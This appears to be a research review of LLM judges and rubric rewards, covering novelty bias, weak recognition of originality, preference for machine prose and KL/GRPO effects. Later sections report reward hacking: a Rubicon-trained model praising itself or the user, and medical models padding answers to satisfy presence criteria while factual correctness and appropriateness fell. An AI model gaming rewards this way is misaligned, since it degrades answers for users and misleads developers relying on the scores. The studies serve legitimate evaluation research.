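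Abstracts with these phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average, depending on the broad subject area. The difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour in all four areas. In medicine and the life sciences, for example, it was 0.116 points for originality and 0.002 for rigour.

These differences are small, and researchers whose work is more original may have more reason to call it new. The national assessment had deleted its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall could compare ChatGPT's scores only with the average for each university department. In 33 of 34 subjects, ChatGPT ranked articles higher relative to these averages when they claimed novelty, but department averages can't show whether a particular article deserved its score.

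Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence. In one that Kousha and Thelwall describe, language models rewrote 120 conference papers to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Five LLM reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher than the originals and the cautious versions lower, though the effect varied between models. Together with the results for the 99,245 articles, this experiment suggests that LLMs give higher scores to papers that sound more novel.

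Machado's study of Austrian grant proposals is consistent with this. ChatGPT-4o compared pairs of proposals and chose which to fund. Unlike the human reviewers, it didn't favour the proposals that humans had rated as more novel. A judge can be impressed by the word "novel" and still fail to recognise a new idea. But the result doesn't show that ChatGPT-4o penalised novelty, and the sample of 139 proposals is small.

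### A judge trained on citations

A developer can train a judge on how scientists responded to past research instead of writing criteria for good research. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts and was rewarded for choosing the more cited paper. Their most accurate trained judge was right for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It was right for 83.1% of pairs of papers published in 2025, after the period covered by its training data.

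Tong and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict citations, but they didn't test whether it rates novel papers differently from less novel papers of equal merit. So their results don't show whether the model penalizes novelty or favors papers that only appear novel.

Citation patterns give some reason to expect a penalty for novelty. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers tend to gain recognition late and are less likely to be among the most cited if researchers count only the first few years. According to Social Science Space, moderately novel papers became significantly more likely than others to be highly cited only when the count covered at least nine years. Pairing papers of the same age doesn't solve this, because the conventional paper may be ahead after two years and behind after ten. A judge trained on the early count would learn to prefer the conventional paper,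 even without a written criterion against novelty.

Tong and colleagues also used their judge as a reward to train a second model to propose research ideas, so any such preference could affect the ideas that model learns to produce. Researchers could test for the preference by training two judges on the same older papers, one using citations from the first two years and the other using citations from the first ten. If the two-year judge ranked novel papers lower than the ten-year judge did, the shorter citation period would be the likely cause.

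## Language models judging creative writing

The lighthouse story told as a maintenance log outscores the conventional story only if the judge notices its inventive use of form and awards the 5 points for it. A judge who sees only a story with no named hero and no ending will still give the log 6 points and the conventional story 10. The judge in a rubric reward is normally a language model, so the model's ability to recognise originality matters as much as the wording of the rubric.

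### Fourteen questions about 48 stories

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Chakrabarty and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts Torrance's approach to finished stories. Three experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 48 stories, giving 2,016 verdicts. Three of the questions concern originality in thought, in form, and in theme and content. Others concern flexibility, for example in structure or in perspective and voice. Although the questions are set in advance, a story written as a maintenance log could pass on "originality in form" even if nobody had expected that form.

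Language models answered these questions poorly. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* that, in the 2024 study, even the best models of the time fell short of a human expert. They then tested a newer model, GPT-5, on the three originality questions and two of the flexibility questions. GPT-5 read the story, the question and one example of an expert's earlier judgement, then predicted whether the same expert had answered yes. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the experts' verdicts.

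Most of GPT-5's errors came from being too strict. For every 100 times an expert answered yes, GPT-5 also answered yes about 26 times and missed the other 74. It also answered yes about 20 times when the expert had answered no. By Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' own figures, 57% of its yes answers were right, although they write that these answers were almost always wrong.

With a miss rate like this, the repaired lighthouse rubric would still give the conventional story a higher reward, even though the criterion for inventive form is a good one. Suppose the judge never credits the conventional story with inventive form, and recognises the log's form with probability p. The log's average score is then 6 + 5p, which is higher than the conventional story's 10 only if p is above 0.8. At GPT-5's recognition rate of 0.26, the log would average 7.3.

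These figures have wide margins of error because there were only 48 stories. GPT-5 also had to predict one expert's view, and experts disagree, so even an excellent judge would have missed some passes. Small models that Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained on the experts' verdicts in the ordinary way reached an agreement of only 0.11 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate method, which gave the model a number showing how much an expert's explanation had changed its prediction, reached 0.36 to 0.43. By their formula, that number comes from the explanation of the same verdict the model has to predict, so it may reveal the answer. This makes it hard to know how well the method would work on a new story that no expert has explained.

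An LLM judge can be more reliable on one criterion than on another. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how five LLM judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, the models agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed with one another. On two more subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%. The judges and answers were the same for all three criteria, so the difference must come from the criteria themselves. The study didn't test stories, but a story rubric also mixes easy criteria with hard ones. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy only on the whole rubric could find that it is high and miss that the judge fails on the one criterion that rewards originality.

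### Human plots, machine plots and repeated scores

An LLM judge did better in one test, rating human plots above machine plots on average. For *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues collected 150 plots by people, including film synopses from the internet, and 150 by language models. The judge scored each plot from 1 to 5 on its background, logic, development and originality. The human plots averaged 2.69 and the machine plots 2.02. Given the spread of the scores, and assuming both sets followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen machine plot about 76% of the time.

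This is a respectable result, but Lu and colleagues simply labelled the human plots creative and the machine plots uncreative. A judge could do well by recognising films from its training data or the habits of older language models, rather than originality. When people compared random pairs from the study's datasets, they picked the item labelled more creative 73% of the time, so the labels were only roughly right.

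The judge did less well on practical problems, such as achieving a goal with objects not designed for it. Unconventional solutions averaged 3.02 and conventional ones 2.60, with a lot of overlap. Lu and colleagues also report that the judge's scores from three runs on the same item were consistent only 40% of the time. How serious this is depends on what counts as consistent. If all three scores had to be identical, a judge that gave one score 72% of the time and a neighbouring score 28% of the time would also be consistent in about 40% of cases.

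Random variation of this kind is less worrying in a reward than a consistent preference for the wrong kind of story. The same is true of expert ratings.

### Judges that put novelty first

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that LLM judges are not biased against novelty. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. Some concern novelty or usefulness, while others concern enjoyment, technology or context, such as whether a product has a famous brand. Lyu and colleagues asked six language models to rate how important each standard was. They counted a standard as part of a model's concept of creativity if its average rating was clearly above the middle of the scale.

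Averaged over the six models, 17 of the 26 standards passed, including all of those related to novelty, which took most of the top places in the ranking. Four of the five contextual standards failed. Models that simply disliked novelty would probably not have produced this ranking.

Lyu and colleagues then tested the models on real ideas. They had 293 people write 1,103 ideas for two workplace problems and a water conservation task. Three trained people and the six models rated every idea for creativity. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the people's, and the individual models differed:

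| Model | Standards used, out of 26 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 0.41 |

Of the six models, the two with the narrowest standards focused most on novelty and agreed least with people. If the main fault of LLM judges were undervaluing novelty, these two should have agreed with people most. But six models are too few to show that broader standards cause better judgement, and GPT-4.1 mini may have rated ideas better for some unrelated reason.

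A correlation of 0.50 is also better than it looks, because the human ratings were imperfect. If the three raters agreed about as well as the poets who judged haiku, their average would have a reliability of 0.60, and even a judge that perfectly matched their shared view could expect a correlation of only √0.60, or 0.77. Trained raters probably agreed more than that, which would raise that figure. The average of the six models did no better than the best single model, so the models probably shared many errors.

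A model can rank novelty first and still fail to recognise it, for example by treating an unfamiliar form as a mistake. The people in Mueller and colleagues' experiments also expressed positive attitudes to creativity but could fail to recognise it, and LLM judges have favoured research questions that only looked new. A more direct test would be to check whether models underrate the most novel of the ideas that people consider equally creative, which Lyu and colleagues didn't do. They also studied short practical ideas, and a story has many more places where a judge could miss originality.

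In their third study, 1,195 people and the same kinds of model rated 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding information about a product's social and market context significantly changed the people's ratings but left the models' largely unchanged. This difference from humans could be an advantage in a reward, because a developer who wants original stories probably doesn't want the scores to depend on whether the stories are fashionable.

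### What agreement between judges is worth

If one LLM judge is unreliable, the natural remedy is to use several and trust them when they agree. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) examined how much that agreement means. The study had 32 language models respond to 100 writing tasks, and three leading models scored the responses on five criteria per task. The researchers ran the whole exercise at 11 settings of randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

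The judges agreed almost perfectly about which of the 32 models wrote best, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They agreed less about individual responses, where the average correlation was 0.72. Models were easier to rank because averaging 100 responses per model removes most of the noise, and because the models differed widely in quality, from 1.22 to 7.77 on a scale of 1 to 10. A reward has to separate several responses by one model to the same task, which is harder than what either figure measures. The 0.72 comes from comparing responses to different tasks.

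Song and colleagues also investigated how much of the agreement came from sharing a rubric. For responses from two of the models, they had each judge set out what it knew about the subject and then write its own rubric. Agreement between the judges averaged about 0.24. When the judges instead wrote their own criteria under five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), agreement rose to about 0.62. Song and colleagues therefore attribute 62% of this agreement (0.38 of 0.62) to the shared structure of the rubric. Sharing the rubric's full text made little further difference.

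They conclude that much of the agreement between LLM judges is an illusion, which goes too far. If one judge scores a story on atmosphere and pacing while another scores it on grammar and realism, their totals will differ even if both apply their criteria perfectly. Giving them the same headings makes them measure the same things, which is one of the purposes of a rubric. But as with expert panels, agreement doesn't show that those are the right things to measure.

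Some of Song and colleagues' examples are better evidence of shallow judging. All three judges gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a tutoring business in China, although the government had banned such businesses in 2021. When the judges first had to set out relevant knowledge, one score fell to 6.5 and another to 3.7, but the third judge still gave 9.9. On a creative writing task, one judge gave 9.7 to a response that another marked down to 3.0 for being only an outline of a story. Judges can therefore wrongly accept an outline as a story, as well as wrongly reject a story written as a log.

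The judges also tended to agree less about models that wrote better, with a rank correlation of −0.51 between average quality and agreement across the 32 models. Agreement averaged 0.81 for raw models without further training and 0.76 for models trained to reason. Song and colleagues suggest that surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to judge good writing. A simpler explanation is that correlations shrink when scores are close together. The worst-writing model, which averaged 1.22, had an agreement of 0.60, lower than the best model's 0.62. Nearly all its scores must have been close to the minimum, so they varied too little to correlate strongly.

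Both explanations lead to the same problem in training, because good stories written for one prompt will also have similar scores. This makes the reward noisy for all good stories, but doesn't show that the reward favours conventional ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human ratings, so they couldn't tell which judge was right.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which includes human ratings, describes an attempt to improve rubrics by having a model rewrite the clauses that LLM judges disagreed about most. Five judges from three companies then scored summaries, medical answers and conversations. Rewriting the disputed clauses increased agreement among the judges more than rewriting other clauses did, but it did not detectably improve their agreement with experts. Rewording a clause more clearly does not help if the clause describes the wrong quality.

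### Judges that prefer machine prose to expert prose

Agreement between judges is especially misleading if they share a taste for the way language models write. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that LLMs preferred their own writing to the work of Nobel Prize winners. The LessWrong forum post *on slop 1* describes a test in which the writer ranked human-written text against a model's rewriting of it, without knowing which was which. The writer preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the LLM judge preferred it in 5%. This is one reader's taste, but random errors would have put the judge near 50%, so the judge consistently preferred the model's version.

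*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a larger test that researchers at Meta announced in September 2026. The researchers took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. An LLM judge then saw the original and the replacement in both orders and was told only to decide which was better, without a rubric. The writers and judges were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

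The judges chose the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which one judged. These percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52, the number of examples in a set that Li and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. If that was the sample, judges with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as the lower figure about 7% of the time, but would very rarely produce one as uneven as the higher figure.

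A standard rubric strengthened the judges' preference for machine prose. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the judges scored the machine-written section higher than the original every time. They had also preferred machine prose without any criteria, though not every time, so the preference came partly from the judges and partly from the rubrics.

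The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that the section should mention. A model that crammed a summary of the whole paper into its introduction could therefore meet more criteria than an expert who had carefully left most of it out. This matters for original writing too, because a checklist of things to include doesn't distinguish a deliberate omission, such as the keeper's missing name, from an oversight.

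In their experiment, Li and colleagues assume that the original sections were better because experts wrote them and the papers were of high quality, but they don't report having independent readers compare the originals with the replacements. In some cases the machine-written introduction may have been clearer. The expert-written sections also weren't necessarily more original, since a restrained, well-focused abstract is good academic writing but entirely conventional.

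Lu and colleagues' judge, by contrast, scored human plots above machine plots, so LLM judges don't seem to prefer machine writing in every case. The machine plots came from older models and had less varied story arcs and worse pacing, which may have made them easy to mark down. The risk that a judge will favor machine text is probably greatest when the text is fluent and thorough and its weaknesses are matters of taste or selection.

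### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Li and colleagues tried to correct the rubrics without asking experts for ratings. They relied on the large supply of good writing that experts have already published:

1. Take an expert text and hide part of it, such as a paper's introduction.
2. Have a language model write its own version of the hidden part.
3. Give a second model a set of general instructions, and have it write a rubric for the hidden part after reading only the rest of the text.
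4. Have a judge score both versions with that rubric, and subtract the model's score from the expert's.
5. Show the results to another model, which revises the general instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times and keep the best instructions.

Li and colleagues told the model in step 5 to widen the gap based on genuine quality rather than superficial signs of machine writing. They also limited the length of the instructions so the model couldn't keep adding criteria.

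The first test of this approach used 52 examples from 13 papers, with eight papers for developing the instructions and five for checking them. On those five, the expert sections initially scored 4.2 points lower than the machine sections. After five rounds, the expert sections scored 2.76 points higher. The new rubrics rewarded sections that stuck to their purpose, chose details carefully and used few words. These rubrics relied much less on each paper's particular contents.

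Most of the improvement came from lower scores for the machine-written sections. Over the whole process, the average score of the expert sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the machine sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The learned rubrics therefore captured the faults of machine writing much better than the strengths of expert writing. Capturing strengths matters more for rewarding originality, because a text can avoid every known fault and still be ordinary.

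Even with improved rubrics, the scores depended on which model was judging. Li and colleagues had several models apply the same learned rubrics to stories, Wikipedia articles and paper sections. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored machine writing above human writing, by an average of 0.55 points for stories and 0.39 for Wikipedia articles. The stronger judges scored the human writing higher.

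Li and colleagues also generated rubrics from the whole text, including the expert's version of the hidden part. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the expert's lead on the checking papers was 2.49 points with these rubrics and 1.79 with rubrics written blind. Reading an excellent response seems to reveal criteria that are hard to foresee. But a rubric written from one text will also favour that text's contents, so some of the extra lead doesn't reflect quality. Such a rubric could even lower the score of another excellent response that took a different approach.

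The method may also have learned to detect human authors instead of quality. To test this, Li and colleagues scored papers sorted by writing quality. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. A rubric that only detected human authors should have given similar leads in all three groups, so the result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rubrics can recognise original writing. Every training pair treats the human version as the better one, so the method is never trained on a case where a model wrote something excellent and new.

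The human check was very small. Li and colleagues trained a model with the learned rubrics, then compared its writing with that of the same model before training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its story continuations by 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgements were the human evidence behind a public claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, to have "solved the AI slop problem" (slop is fluent but poor machine writing). The margins are too large to be luck, but the raters were the researchers themselves, and they used their own papers for the academic sections. Because both versions were machine-written, the check shows that training improved the model but doesn't show that its writing matched an expert's.

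### Learning from upvotes

Another approach is to train the judge directly on readers' choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people post short fiction in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

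Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality because a story posted early has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also balanced the pairs by length, since the more popular story was longer in 65% of cases. Without this balancing, a judge trained on the votes learned to choose the longer story most of the time.

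The best trained judges agreed with the votes in 78% of test pairs. Asking a trained judge to write out its reasoning first reduced its accuracy to 72%. The best judge that worked only from a prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed in 73% of pairs, and small open models agreed in 56% to 60%. These prompted judges are now old, so current models might close the gap. The trained judges also learned the tastes of the same forum that supplied the test, so their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean they judge fiction better.

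A further experiment suggests that little of this taste carried over to other readers. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a trained judge to pick the best and worst in each set. When 46 people recruited online read these pairs, they preferred the judge's favourite 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The stories may have been too similar for anyone to have strong preferences, or the judge may have learned to rank human stories in ways that don't work for machine-written ones.

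Popular stories can also be original. In the 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read, the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while the losing ones were often dry, confusing or strangely worded. A judge trained on these votes could therefore reward surprise, but mainly the kind that readers enjoy at once. The maintenance log has dry entries, odd wording and no punchline. Its readers have to work out what the keeper is feeling, and someone scrolling through a forum may not make the effort. Fein and colleagues call upvotes an imperfect proxy that may also reflect the community's norms.

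### Learning from editors

Expert editors read more carefully than people scrolling through a forum. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* introduces Writing Quality Reward Models, which are trained on expert edits, and reports that professionals' judgements confirmed the models' scores. It defines good writing as having few clichés, not too many peculiar words, no unnecessary ornament and no overly sweet or polished tone. A judge trained this way should be less likely to overrate smooth machine prose than one that is only prompted.

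Adding "avoids clichés and empty phrases" to an ordinary rubric doesn't easily get the same result either. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had expert writers mark slop in news articles and other texts, and found that even models trained to reason couldn't identify it reliably, so this criterion, though sensible, also needs a better judge.

But that definition of good writing only lists faults to avoid. The story in which Tom Harker quarrels with his daughter and makes up at dawn could meet it after a light edit without becoming any more original. The rule about peculiar words might work against the maintenance log, whose technical vocabulary is part of its effect. Fein and colleagues argue that local edits are well suited to improving style but not to comparing whole stories. An editor who corrects the conventional story sentence by sentence will improve its prose, but will probably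 never suggest telling it as a maintenance log. A judge trained only on such edits has been trained on few examples of that kind of choice.

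## Models trained on fixed rubrics

An LLM judge that overlooks the originality of a finished story gets one grade wrong, but if it supplies a rubric reward, its mistakes also affect what the model writes next. Two systems from 2025 showed that models can learn open-ended tasks from rubrics written in advance, and several studies from 2026 looked for qualities that got worse while the scores improved. Almost none of this work measured originality, so most of it can only suggest how a fixed rubric might discourage original responses.

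### Criteria taken from a good answer

In Rubrics as Rewards, language models write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with reference answers as a substitute for expert guidance. GPT-4o wrote rubrics from the medical answers, and o3-mini wrote them from the science answers. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

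Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, without a rubric. They report that the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Some of the HealthBench gain could come from general skill at satisfying rubrics, but this is less likely to explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is scored against an answer key.

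A smaller experiment varied the source of the reward and tested each model on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. In all three rubric versions, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave a single overall mark.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
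| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When the language model was given a reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones. This works well in medicine, where good answers to a question mostly agree on the facts. Good stories don't need to have anything in common, so a rubric based on a story written as a maintenance log might reward dated entries and penalize a conventional story.

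Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every prompt, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. This list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. That is a problem for rewarding originality, since broad criteria leave the most room for qualities that nobody foresaw. But the experiment covered only medicine and science, and broad criteria may work better for fiction.

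### Rubicon's writing scores

The second system, Rubicon, was meant for writing and conversation. It is unrelated to Rubricon, which generates rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. People wrote some of them, language models wrote others, and some were written jointly. Some rubrics apply to a single prompt and others to a type of task.

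For creative and emotional tasks, experts chose the dimensions before anyone collected examples. One general rubric has three criteria: how well the response connects with the user, what it contributes intellectually, and how well it is composed. The second criterion mentions "novel reframing", and the rubric includes an instruction to mark down formulaic responses. The maintenance log could score well on all three criteria because none requires a name or an ending.

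Rubicon can also combine marks in more complicated ways than a weighted sum:

- A veto cancels the whole reward if a response fails a critical criterion.
- A saturation rule gives less and less extra credit for excelling on one dimension.
- An interaction rule lets the value of one criterion depend on another.
- A stretching rule enlarges the differences between high scores.

The stretching rule could help an excellent story stand out from a merely good one. The saturation rule could make it harder for a story to stand out if it is brilliant in one respect and ordinary in the rest, though Sadler thought such work might deserve a top grade. Vetoes are risky for unusual work because a response can lose all its credit when the judge misreads it once.

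Huang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples, starting with instructions that a computer could check and moving on to open-ended tasks. Its average score over seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of DeepSeek-V3, a model about 22 times larger. Its scores on the two writing tests rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on Creative Writing V3 and from 75.7 to 80.1 on WritingBench.

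These are good results, but they don't show whether the writing became more original. Creative Writing V3 combines 22 criteria, which *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists in full. They include coherence, elegant prose and believable characters. Only one, "Unsurprising or Uncreative", comes close to originality, and Huang and colleagues report only the total. If the criteria count equally, 21 of them could improve by 5 points out of 100 while the one about creativity got 15 points worse, and the total would still rise by about 4.

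The one detailed example of the trained style is livelier than the untrained model's answer, but it doesn't follow its rubric, which asked for plain, restrained prose without clichés. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model invented a solo trek through the Alps, describing its body as "a symphony of ache" and the valley as a mosaic of forests and lakes. The untrained model had replied that it had no such experiences and offered some suggestions. The judge may therefore have given credit for the requested style when it was absent.

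Huang and colleagues found that training the model on one kind of rubric could make it worse at tasks covered by another. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered two scores for following instructions by about 6 points. They write that training only on rubrics for following instructions reduced creativity, but the figure they give is a 2.2-point drop on a test of emotional intelligence.

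The Rubicon researchers also found that the model was exploiting the rubrics. After studying responses with suspiciously high scores, they added a rubric for the later stages of training that gives zero to any response that praises itself or the user's question. Rubicon's rubrics were therefore not entirely fixed, though adding one rubric was a much smaller change than revising the criteria throughout training.

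### How a small gap becomes a large one

A rubric doesn't have to be very wrong to make a kind of response almost disappear. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from its starting point, so that it doesn't lose abilities it already had. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. KL is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's responses, where p₀ is a response's probability under the starting model and p is its probability under the new one.

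To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response A to response B. The average reward changes in proportion to r(B) − r(A), where r is the reward. The penalty changes in proportion to β × [log(p(B)/p₀(B)) − log(p(A)/p₀(A))]. At the optimum these two changes must be equal, because otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would help. Rearranging gives

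p(B)/p(A) = p₀(B)/p₀(A) × exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

This is true of every pair of responses, so the best policy is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β).

Suppose the starting model writes conventional stories like A with probability 0.90 and maintenance logs like B with probability 0.02, or one log for every 45 conventional stories. Under the original lighthouse rubric, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. If β is 0.1, the exponential is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and the trained model writes one log for about every 2,500 conventional stories. If B scores 1.0 and A scores 0.6 instead, the exponential is e⁴, or about 55, and logs become slightly more common than conventional stories.

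| β | Logs per conventional story if logs score 0.6 and conventional stories 1.0 | Logs per conventional story if the scores are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,457 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 134,000 | 66 to 1 |

At β = 0.1, even one extra mistake makes logs much rarer. If the judge also counts the log's clipped entries as language errors, B drops from 0.6 to 0.5, and the frequency of logs falls from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 6,700.

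The formula also shows that a rubric's effect depends heavily on how well the judge recognises originality. Under the repaired rubric, which includes a criterion for inventive use of form, a perfect judge would raise the share of logs from 1 in 45 to about 1 in 23 at β = 0.1. A judge with GPT-5's recognition rate of 26% would lower it to about 1 in 270 using the same rubric.

Training rarely reaches this optimum, and some developers use no drift penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy under the formula gives all its probability to the highest-scoring responses.

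The training algorithm can also directly enlarge small gaps between scores. Most of the studies here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 15 conventional stories that score 1.0 and one log that scores 0.6, the log's adjusted reward is −3.87. If the log scored 0.99, its adjusted reward would still be −3.87, because the standard deviation shrinks with the gap. The division enlarges small advantages in the same way, so a log that scored slightly above the others would get +3.87.

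The model also has to write a log before it can learn from one. If it starts out writing logs with a probability of 0.02, only about 28% of groups of 16 outputs would contain at least one. A few unlucky scores early in training could therefore make logs too rare for later training to correct the mistake.

### Rewarding what is present

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed study of how models exploit rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected unanimously by three leading models.

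With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or was only loosely on topic.

Correcting the second kind of mistake could make a judge worse at grading fiction. A medical answer shouldn't get credit for a warning it only implies, but a story may convey a character's fear entirely by implication. A judge strict enough for medicine might mark that fear as missing.

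A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' structure may explain this. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against faults had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria against faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. If these shares reflect the weights, the first change added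 about 13 points out of 100 to the reward and the second subtracted less than 0.2, so the model had little reason to avoid the faults.

The lighthouse rubric has nearly the same imbalance. Nine of its ten points are for including something, and one is for avoiding language errors. This encourages a model to add sensory details to every scene, whether or not they help.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Longer answers, more claims and more satisfied presence criteria went together, but they didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem disappeared. They trained each model only once and used language models as judges in all these comparisons. They didn't measure originality. Their results show that a model can get better at a rubric while its answers get worse in ways the rubric hardly covers, and in a story, one of those ways could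 be a loss of originality.

### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) offered another explanation for the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed on gaps in the rubrics. The study kept every criterion word for word and changed only the rule for combining them, so it is the best evidence here on whether adding up the scores can do harm by itself.

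The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the share of points it earned on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness was how well it met separate criteria that physicians wrote and that weren't used in training, such as whether the response clearly states that the user needs emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
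|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups that must be met in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum of rubric scores more than halved appropriateness, a loss of 28.1 points. When the judge instead read the same rubric and gave one overall mark, the trained model recovered 10.7 of those points, or 38%. Three training runs with the overall mark gave almost identical results. Limiting response length made little difference, so the problem was not simply that the answers were too long. Changing the weights didn't help either.

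When a reward is the sum of rubric criteria, meeting an easy criterion adds as much as meeting a difficult one of equal weight. The researchers showed this before training by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and still failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

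A holistic mark could help original work for a similar reason. The judge doesn't have to take off 2 points for a missing name when leaving it out suits a maintenance log. Grouping the criteria could lower the log's score. If the name, resolution and sensory description criteria had to be met together, the log would also lose its 2 points for description and drop from 6 to 4. Both changes helped in medicine, but only holistic marking seems likely to help an unusual story.

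The researchers also tried a drift penalty. Appropriateness stayed at 25.8 and 27.9 with weak penalties and recovered to 49.3 with a stronger one of 0.04, but at that strength the model learned very little. (This value isn't comparable with the β of 0.1 in the lighthouse example, because GRPO rescales the rewards.) A strong penalty might preserve the few logs that a model already writes, but it wouldn't teach the model to write better ones.

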